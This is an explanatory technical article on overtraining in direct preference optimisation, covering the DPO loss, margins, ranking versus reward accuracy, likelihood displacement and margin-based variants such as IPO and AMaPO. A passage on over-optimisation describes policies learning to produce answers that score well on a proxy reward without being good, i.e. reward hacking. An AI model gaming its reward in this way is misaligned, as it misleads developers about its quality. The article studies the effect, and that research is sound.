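# Overtraining in preference optimisation: how training harder on preference pairs can damage what it does not reward

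## What training on preference pairs does, and what counts as overtraining

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons which of two passable answers people like better. By then it has already learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and usually also to imitate good answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. One widely used method of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Overtraining happens when the model is trained too long or too hard at this stage, so that the training figures keep improving while the model gets worse at something its developers care about.

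The training data consist of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one that an annotator marked as better (the chosen answer) and one marked as worse (the rejected answer). The manual of a popular training library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are rarely so clear-cut. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a standard testbed, contains about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

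A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a 37% chance, has a log-probability of about −40 and a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A difference of 1 between two log-probabilities means a factor of 2.7 in probability, and a difference of 5 means a factor of 148. Long answers tend to have low log-probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

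### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

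Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. In the second step the developers train the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes as π, to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The policy maximises

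average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the training objective penalises this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by e to the power r(x, y)/β, and divides by a constant Z(x) so that everything sums to one:

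π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This gives the probability of a human choice in terms of only the policy and the reference model, so one can fit the policy to the pairs directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

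In the compact notation of Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ),

with Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)].

y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The first bracket is the gap between their log-probabilities under the policy, and the second is the same gap under the reference model. The margin, Δ, is the first minus the second, or how much the gap has grown. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The policy and reference model are identical at the start, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair and every β. The loss falls whenever Δ rises. Kruzhilov shows that β multiplies the gradient and so changes the size of each update. The usual description of β, as the strength of the pull towards the reference model in the reward problem it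 came from, leaves this out.

The KL penalty in the reward problem covers every answer the policy might write, but the DPO loss uses the reference model only on the two answers in each pair. Minimising that loss exactly on ideal data would still give the policy that is optimal under the penalty. A real run, however, has finitely many pairs and steps, and no term in its loss directly measures changes to answers outside those pairs.

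The other loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, which assumes that the odds of preferring one answer to another multiply. If people favour answer A over B by three to one, and B over C by three to one, they must favour A over C by nine to one. Real preferences may well not follow this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that when they don't, some error can remain however large the model is. The rule can fail even when people rank the answers consistently, without cycles.

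### Four measures and one worked pair

Papers on DPO report several figures that sound alike, and much confusion about overtraining comes from swapping one for another.

The margin Δ, defined above, compares the policy with the reference model and has no upper limit. Hugging Face's library logs the margin multiplied by β, so comparing logged values can be misleading when runs use different β, because the values are on different scales.

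Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose margin is positive. A pair counts as right if training has moved the gap in the right direction at all, even if the rejected answer is still more probable. Wills and colleagues call this measure contextual preference accuracy. In their analysis, a low DPO loss keeps it close to the best attainable value, with a shortfall of at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. They state that high reward accuracy does not establish that the answers are better.

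Ranking accuracy is stricter than reward accuracy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, whatever the reference model did. The two accuracies can differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen answer is a long paragraph on VPN services and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is higher by 457.6. A margin of 1 is enough for this pair to count towards reward accuracy, but ranking accuracy requires a margin of at least 457.6. Because longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, Chen and colleagues also report a version that averages over tokens. On one set of human judgements, Zephyr 7B, a well-known DPO model, scored 42% without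 that correction and 54% with it. They also found that DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking.

Win rate is how often a judge prefers an answer the model has written to one from a rival model or to a reference text. The judge is now usually another language model. In the original DPO experiments, with GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. A weakness of this measure is that the judge's choices can differ from people's. GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did until the researchers told it to value concision. With that instruction, it agreed with human raters on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65%).

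One invented preference pair shows how the first three measures change. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, and β is 0.1.

| | Reference model | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −40 | −43 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −38 | −42 | −46 |
| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Margin Δ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
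| Loss | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.554 |
| Right by reward accuracy | tie | yes | yes |
| Right by ranking accuracy | no | no | yes |
| Chosen answer less likely by a factor of | – | 20 | 148 |

This training succeeded by the loss, the margin and both accuracies, but it made the answer that people preferred about 148 times less likely. The margin has reached 3 (the library would show 0.3), the loss has dropped by a fifth, and the ranking, wrong at the start, is now right. The preferred answer gained on the rejected one only because the rejected one became nearly 3,000 times less likely. Hugging Face's library logs the chosen answer's log-probability separately, so developers can see the fall if they check it.

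A better outcome can produce the same loss. If the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −39 while the rejected answer's fell to −40, the margin would still be 3 and the loss 0.554, but the chosen answer would be 2.7 times more likely than at the start.

### Where the damage can appear

The most surprising effect is that the chosen answer in the same pair also becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. It is less clear that this matters than the factor of 148 suggests, since nobody expects a model to reproduce one particular answer word for word. If the answer has 40 tokens and the fall spreads evenly, each token has become only about 12% less likely. But the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so other answers have gained whatever probability these two lost, and the loss function has no term that determines which ones. Chen and colleagues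 point out that these may be undesirable texts outside the training data.

The model can also get worse on other pairs, because all pairs share the same weights, and an update that widens the gap in one pair shifts the probabilities in the rest. The risk is greatest for opposing pairs, which reward a quality that the training pairs tend to penalise. A model that learns from harmlessness pairs to prefer refusals may rank a refusal above a useful reply where the useful reply was right. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. After the harmlessness training, only 39.3% of the held-out helpfulness pairs had a larger margin than before, and the decline was worst among pairs where the model had been most confident.

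Bad orderings can also have causes other than overtraining. In a toy problem with three answers, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports that DPO ranked the best answer last when one of the three comparisons had 50 labels and the other two had 5 each. With 10 labels for each comparison, DPO no longer ranked it last. The uneven label counts and the limits of the policy caused the bad ordering, and a shorter run would have hidden the problem without fixing it.

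Users see the answers the model writes freely, and standard DPO affects these only indirectly. During training, it adjusts probabilities on a fixed set of texts, many of which the current model might never produce, and it never samples from the policy. The worked pair therefore can't show how the model's own writing changes, so someone has to sample answers from the model and judge them.

### Overtraining, overfitting and over-optimisation

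Overtraining is preference training carried past the point where more steps, or stronger ones, worsen the output quality or the rankings one cares about. Whether a run is overtrained depends on the measure, because the quality of its written answers can peak and decline while its ranking accuracy is still rising.

Ordinary overfitting is different. Its usual sign is that the loss on the training pairs keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs (the validation loss) starts to rise, because the model has begun to fit peculiarities of the training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained two small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, for five passes over the data, and in most runs the validation loss was lowest at the end of the first pass.

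Overtraining can begin before overfitting does. Within that first stretch of the Pythia run, win rate and ranking accuracy initially rose together. Then win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and both training and test loss kept falling. The model was getting worse at writing even as it got better at telling good answers from bad on pairs it had never seen. This is one small model on one dataset, with win rates from 500 prompts, so the exact point where win rate peaked deserves little weight. The order of events is still enough to distinguish overtraining from overfitting. It also suggests that adding more data of the same kind, the usual cure for overfitting, may do little for overtraining, because the model was already improving on new pairs.

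A much larger and more recent experiment found a similar result. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes under many combinations of learning rate and β. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, where 0 is the best run in the grid and 1 the worst. Part of this regret arises because losses under different β are not comparable, but the relation between validation loss and benchmark performance stayed erratic when they held β fixed.

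The worst settings left the model worse than the checkpoint it started from. A run that had merely learned too little would have ended near its starting point, so in those cases the training did harm.

Over-optimisation is an older, related concept, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising a proxy reward lowers the true one. The founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained policies against imperfect copies of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. The common explanation is that the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, including some unlike anything in that model's training data, and learns to produce ones that score well without being good.

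*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and two of its relatives, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and submits no new answers during training. The decline often began before the model had seen the whole dataset once. The paper concedes that "reward hacking" is not well defined for such methods, which is a good reason to use a separate term for what happens here. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO had already raised the possibility that a slight late dip in its own win-rate curves was over-optimisation.

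## Why DPO keeps widening gaps that are already right

Widening the gap in any pair lowers the DPO loss, even if the model already ranks that pair correctly. Much of a long run can therefore go into pairs that need no more training. Differentiating the loss gives the size of each pair's contribution to an update.

### The weight on each pair

The loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope with respect to the margin is −βσ(−βΔ). A training step moves the model's parameters downhill on the loss, so the pair changes them in proportion to

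βσ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The bracketed term is the direction that widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The gradient weight in front of it sets how strongly the pair counts. This weight shrinks as the margin Δ grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite margin. With β = 0.1, it is 0.050 at Δ = 0, 0.027 at Δ = 10 and 0.005 at Δ = 30. If updates for other pairs push the margin below zero, the weight rises towards its ceiling of β, or 0.1 here.

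Every pair starts with the same weight because every margin starts at zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives step by step. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that two answers with scores far apart on a grading rubric get the same initial weight as two with nearly equal scores. Developers can favour clear-cut pairs by discarding the others, but this can leave far fewer pairs for training. In the same study, raising the minimum score gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

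The margin measures how far the gap has moved since the reference model, so the weight does not show which answer is now more probable under the policy. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 20 higher than the rejected answer in one pair and 20 lower in another. Both pairs start at a weight of 0.050. Once both margins have grown by 10, both weights are 0.027, although the policy now ranks the first pair correctly by 30 and the second still wrongly by 10. A pair gets extra weight only if its margin lags behind the rest, whether or not the policy ranks it correctly.

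The fading weight slows the growth of the margin. If the bracket stayed constant and the model trained on one pair alone, moving the margin from 10 to 30 would take about 7 times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 10, and moving it from 30 to 50 would take about 48 times as many. A single solved pair therefore soon adds little, but a dataset can contain many of them, and ten pairs at a margin of 30 together have about as much weight as one pair that training has not yet moved. The bracket also differs from pair to pair, so the weight alone does not determine how fast a gap grows.

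Chen and colleagues give an example from a DPO run on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. One pair concerns how to apply fondant to a cake, and the reference model already favoured the chosen answer by 562. By the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair had fallen from 0.693 to 0.052, entirely because training had widened the gap further.

### How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking

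For misranked pairs, a theorem in the same paper gives the exact loss at which the ranking becomes right. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the chosen one by c. The policy then ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). This is because the policy's own gap between chosen and rejected is Δ − c, so the ranking becomes right when Δ reaches c. The loss falls steadily as Δ rises, and at Δ = c it equals −log σ(βc).

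With β = 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Reference model misranks by c | Loss at which the ranking becomes right | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

A misranking of 20 means that the rejected answer is almost 500 million times more probable than the chosen one, which is not unusual for long texts. If each token has a 37% chance, as in the earlier example, this happens when the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. By the time the model is about to rank such a pair correctly, the pair's weight has dropped to a quarter of its starting value. For a misranking of 50, it has dropped to little more than a hundredth. The average loss over a dataset can therefore fall substantially before many rankings change.

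In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still prefer the rejected answer. They argue that the gradient becomes too weak to move a policy out of this space. They also show that when β is very large, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, −Δ), which is zero once the policy's gap exceeds the reference model's gap, even if both gaps are negative and the policy still prefers the rejected answer.

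Fading weights cannot fully explain this, though. Chen and colleagues list the hardest pairs, including three that the reference model misranked by 457.6, 423.4 and 418.7. At the best checkpoint, the losses for these three, averaged over three runs, were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.693. A loss above 0.693 means a negative margin, so training had made these rankings worse in at least some runs. At a loss of 3.05, the gradient weight is about 95% of its maximum. These pairs had plenty of weight, so it is more likely that updates for other pairs pushed them the wrong way.

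Nor would perfect training correct every ranking. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best attainable margin is

Δ* = (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α)).

With β = 0.1 and three people in four preferring the chosen answer, the optimum shifts the log-probability gap by 11 in that answer's favour. A pair that the reference model misranks by 20 would then stay misranked by 9, because the KL penalty in the original reward problem keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback share this misranking. Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for both methods, and the derivation of DPO uses only differences in reward, whatever the sign of the final gap. Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the two methods optimise different objectives, which seems too strong.

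Actual models fall well short even of this optimum. Zephyr 7B had a ranking accuracy of 42%, but Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would give 90% to 100%, depending on β, with a median of 99%. This ideal is somewhat generous because it rests on four raters per pair and treats a unanimous vote as odds of about a thousand to one. Still, that explains only part of the 57-point difference.

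### How often rankings change in practice

Chen and colleagues tracked 1,000 randomly drawn training pairs while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five epochs (passes over the data) on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They sorted the pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly: pairs that stayed right, pairs that stayed wrong, pairs that went from wrong to right, and pairs that went from right to wrong.

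At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were ranked wrongly at the start. It had also made some correctly ranked pairs wrong. For all other pairs, losses fell and margins rose consistently, and most of the growth in margins came from pairs that were already right. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only far into the overfitting phase. The policy's correct rankings were largely inherited from the reference model.

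The gain in ranking accuracy is smaller than "under 10%" might suggest. Before any tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of the training pairs correctly, and Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning hardly changes such figures. Correcting a tenth of the wrongly ranked pairs would add about five percentage points, minus the share of pairs that DPO newly ranks wrongly.

The result also held for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three runs per model, although Llama 2 was trained for only one epoch. All three models are old and small by current standards, and the experiment used one dataset and tracked only training pairs. The theorem is algebraic and applies to any model, but the number of pairs that a newer model badly misranks at the start has to be measured. If the newer reference model had been trained on answers similar in length and style to those in the pairs, DPO might well have far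 fewer large errors to correct.

How much the uncorrected rankings matter is also debatable. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, so length alone may explain much of the misranking. In the VPN pair described earlier, even a model that writes excellent paragraphs would probably give any particular paragraph a lower probability than the two-word reply. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. The experiment does establish that training mostly widened the gaps in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

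### Why there is no finite optimum

When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss has no minimum at which training could stop. The loss, −log σ(βΔ), is positive for every finite margin Δ and approaches zero only as Δ grows without limit, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. The formula for Δ* gives the same result, because at α = 1 the odds are infinite, and so is the best margin.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that DPO has no finite stopping point in a simple setting. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer, so it can change any answer's probability without changing the relative odds of the others. The chosen-to-rejected ratio, relative to the reference model, then goes to infinity in every pair, for every positive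 β. A larger β can change how fast training approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. The limit also leaves most of the policy undetermined, because it requires only that the rejected answers have no probability and the chosen answers have some, however little. This is one reason the probability of a chosen answer can fall.

When labels for the same pair disagree, the optimal margin is finite. If three of four raters prefer the chosen answer and the data include all four votes, pushing the margin beyond 11 (at β = 0.1) raises the loss on the dissenting vote by more than it lowers the loss on the other three. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the DPO problem is convex and has exactly one solution when the data specify how often people prefer each answer in a fixed set to each other answer. Preference datasets rarely contain this information. Most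 have one comparison per prompt and one label per comparison, so the chosen answer gets 100% of the votes, but a single vote is little evidence of what people in general prefer.

The setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse only partly resembles practice. They argue that it is realistic because a model may have billions of parameters and far fewer pairs, but real pairs share parameters, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's margins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the logistic loss can keep increasing margins when the labels are nearly separable, meaning that the model can fit almost all of them at once. A run of one or two epochs also comes nowhere near an infinite margin. In practice, because no finite margin minimises the loss on a pair, the length of the run and the size of the steps decide how wide the gaps become.

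### A fixed target margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which dates from 2023, supplies such a margin. In the notation of Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, its loss is

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. The update widens the margin when it is below 5, by less as it nears the target, and narrows it when it is above 5. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the reasoning behind IPO: DPO had removed a useful restraint along with the separate reward model, and could drift towards policies that always give the same answer. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes a synthetic test on a toy choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

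IPO's drawback is that it gives every pair the same target. At the target, βΔ is one half, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. That is too strong for a near tie and too weak for a pair on which nearly everyone would agree. Rho describes the same problem in terms of rewards, where IPO strengthens the signal from close pairs and weakens it from clear ones, regardless of how informative they are.

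IPO also does not solve the ranking problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model misranks a pair by more than 1/(2β), the ranking is still wrong when the IPO loss is zero. With β = 0.1, this applies to every pair misranked by more than 5. Correcting the VPN pair would require a β of about 0.001, which would set a target of more than 457 for every other pair too.

IPO has performed poorly on written answers. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-written answers rated by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10, the model scored 6.84 before preference training, 7.40 after DPO and 6.50 after IPO, so IPO made it worse. Yang and colleagues also found that IPO did worse than DPO with Llama 3 8B, and a third team, whose method is discussed below, found the same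 in all four of its model set-ups. Different tuning might narrow the difference, but a finite target is evidently not enough to make a better model.

### Targets that vary from pair to pair

A natural next step is to give each pair its own target, but proposals differ on what should determine it. Kim and colleagues convert the difference between two answers' quality ratings into a probability below 1 and train the model to match it, so the target gap widens as the difference in ratings grows. When Gemma 7B was trained on human preferences from Reddit, DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while their method raised it to 7.23. On RewardBench, a test of telling better answers from worse, their method scored 75.6% and DPO scored 73.0%. RewardBench measures reward accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether more rankings became right.

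Fisch and colleagues train a separate reward model and fit the policy to its reward differences, which serve as finite targets. In their experiments this performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and considerably better when they were biased. Rho also trains a reward model first, but uses it to weight each pair's loss, with more weight on close pairs and less on easy ones. In a summarisation test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat the strongest rival method by about 5% in net win rate at ordinary sampling settings. Rho thus treats close pairs as valuable examples, while Kim and colleagues treat them as mostly noise and ask for only a small gap.

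Neither quality differences nor reward models identify the pairs that the policy currently misranks. Yang and colleagues try to target these pairs by subtracting a term from βΔ, which keeps the gradient weight high for longer. They prove that if the term's coefficient is large enough, the optimum ranks every training pair correctly. But the term grows as the two answers become less probable under the reference model, so it is large for long answers in general, even in pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

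*AMaPO*, by Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), goes furthest in tying the weight to the ranking. It builds on SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. This gives each pair a score

r = β · [log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻|],

where |y| is the number of tokens. A positive r means that the policy prefers the chosen answer token for token. SimPO subtracts the same constant from every score before applying the logistic loss. AMaPO instead compares each score with the average of its training batch, µ, and the batch's standard deviation, s. It computes

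γ = max(µ · (µ − r)/s, 0),

and subtracts βe^γ from r if γ is positive, and nothing otherwise. Pairs above the batch average thus get no added margin, and pairs below it get one that grows quickly.

AMaPO's added margin changes abruptly at the batch average. Take a batch with µ = 2 and s = 1, and β = 3, roughly the best value that Deng and colleagues found. A pair with r = 3 gets no added margin, and the slope of its loss is 0.05. A pair with r = 1 gets an added margin of 22, and its slope is almost 1, the maximum, even though the policy already ranks it correctly. Many other pairs below the average may also be right. The formula also needs a positive average, because with a negative µ it would give the added margin to the better-ranked pairs. Pairs above the average still have a small slope that never reaches zero, so AMaPO slows the widening of solved gaps but doesn't stop it.

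The measured gains are real but uneven. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, ranking accuracy came out as follows.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 64.7% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 69.7% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.2% | 81.4% | 82.9% |

Most of AMaPO's improvement over DPO also appeared with SimPO, which has no adaptive margin. Part of the improvement may also come from the measure, because Deng and colleagues treat the length-adjusted score and the plain ranking as equivalent, and the two can disagree when the answers differ in length. The adaptive margin helped more when the answers came from a different source than the training answers. On those answers, the base Mistral model reached 83.6% with AMaPO, 76.1% with SimPO and 68.4% with DPO.

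RM-Bench, a harder test, includes pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. On those pairs, the base Llama model scored 15.0% after training with DPO, compared with 25.4% and 25.6% with the adaptive methods AMaPO and α-DPO. All three scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing.

AMaPO also improved written answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers and the score corrects for length, the base Llama model's win rate was 26.4% with AMaPO, 22.0% with SimPO and 18.2% with DPO. The instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate was 46.1% with AMaPO, 44.7% with SimPO and 40.3% with DPO, but α-DPO did slightly better at 46.6%.

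In the ablation that best tests the argument about solved pairs, Deng and colleagues removed the rule that gives these pairs a margin of zero. The base model's win rate dropped from 26.3% to 22.3%, as expected if widening the gap on solved pairs is harmful. But the instruction-tuned model's win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. The rule therefore clearly helped the base model, but its benefit to the instruction-tuned model is doubtful.

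Pushing hardest on the worst-ranked pairs is also risky because some of their labels are wrong, and a model that strongly prefers the "rejected" answer may be correct. Rho's method therefore reverts to the ordinary DPO loss for pairs on which the reward model strongly contradicts the label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and proposes a loss that estimates the chance that each label is reversed. At a 50% chance, the pair drops out of the update. Above 50%, the update can change direction, so the model learns to prefer the answer marked as rejected. AMaPO has no such safeguard and would give a mislabelled pair close to the maximum weight.

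In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of margin-based losses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a range of methods on HelpSteer3, a dataset that also records how strongly annotators preferred one answer. They then used a reward model to compare each method's answers to 800 prompts with DPO's. The comparison uses win rates, so it does not show whether any method corrected more rankings.

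| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| DPO with a margin set by preference strength | 54.8% |
| ODPO, a similar method | 52.8% |
| γ-PO, with margins that adapt during training | 49.8% |
| MMPO, the method of Kim and colleagues | 45.8% |
| SimPO | 58.9% |
| Khorasani and colleagues' own method, constant scale | 56.6% |
| The same method, scale learned for each prompt | 65.3% |

The methods that only adjust the margin ended up close to 50%, and MMPO did worse than plain DPO despite its earlier gains. The two best results came from methods that also divide log-probabilities by answer length, which fits the pattern in the AMaPO figures. These results come from single runs, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the rival methods, so the exact order means little. Their own method also needed five auxiliary models to learn its scale. Even so, length normalisation has so far helped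 more consistently than any rule for setting the margin.

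## How the preferred answer loses probability along with the rejected one

As the worked pair showed, the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer loses probability. Whether this likelihood displacement happens in a real run depends largely on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are.

### How one update can lower both answers

Each DPO step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, but both pushes act on the same parameters. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected answer. A small step then changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

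chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖².

Here ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, and g⁺·g⁻ is the overlap, which is large when the same parameter changes raise both answers. Jian, Yang and colleagues derive the equivalent formulas for plain probabilities in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025). The chosen answer falls whenever the overlap exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and the overlap is 1.6. The chosen answer then falls by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4, so the gap grows by 1.8 and the loss goes down.

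An overlap that large is possible only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. Training tends to produce this difference because it makes the rejected answer less likely, and less likely tokens generally have longer gradients. Jian and colleagues observed the resulting pattern in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model. The chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. The expression for the chosen answer went from positive to negative during training.

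Shared wording is one source of overlap. If the chosen answer is "The cat sat on the red mat" and the rejected one is "The dog sat on the red mat", the word "The" follows the same prompt in both, so the upward and downward pushes on it cancel exactly. The words "sat on the red mat" follow "cat" in one answer and "dog" in the other. The model's internal features are probably very similar in the two contexts, so making these words less likely after "dog" also makes them less likely after "cat".

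Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, describe this problem in models that answer questions about images. The preferred and rejected answers often name the same objects correctly, and training lowers the probability of those correct words along with that of the rejected answer's mistakes. They argue that the model then relies on common phrasing instead of the picture and invents details.

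### Where the probability goes

Any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers. The clearest evidence of which answers gain it comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in probability during training, averaged across runs.

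| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of No; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
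| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The biggest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to the same word in lowercase or with a leading space. The smaller fall for "Sure" was worse because some of the probability went to "No". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Catastrophic displacement was common when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

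The arithmetic of the output layer explains why training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" can make it say "Yes". The model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

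Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how plain a reply it makes. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points towards plain and away from negative. A step of size 1 in this direction adds 2 to the score of "Yes", 0 to "No" and −2 to "Never". If "Yes" began at 5%, "No" at 85% and "Never" at 10%, they end at 30%, 69% and 1%. The numbers are invented, but the rule is the one Razin and colleagues derive for updates to the internal state.

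Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large numbers of training pairs, limited model capacity or the supervised stage before DPO. The one-token experiments show that none of these is necessary. Displacement also occurred when Razin and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

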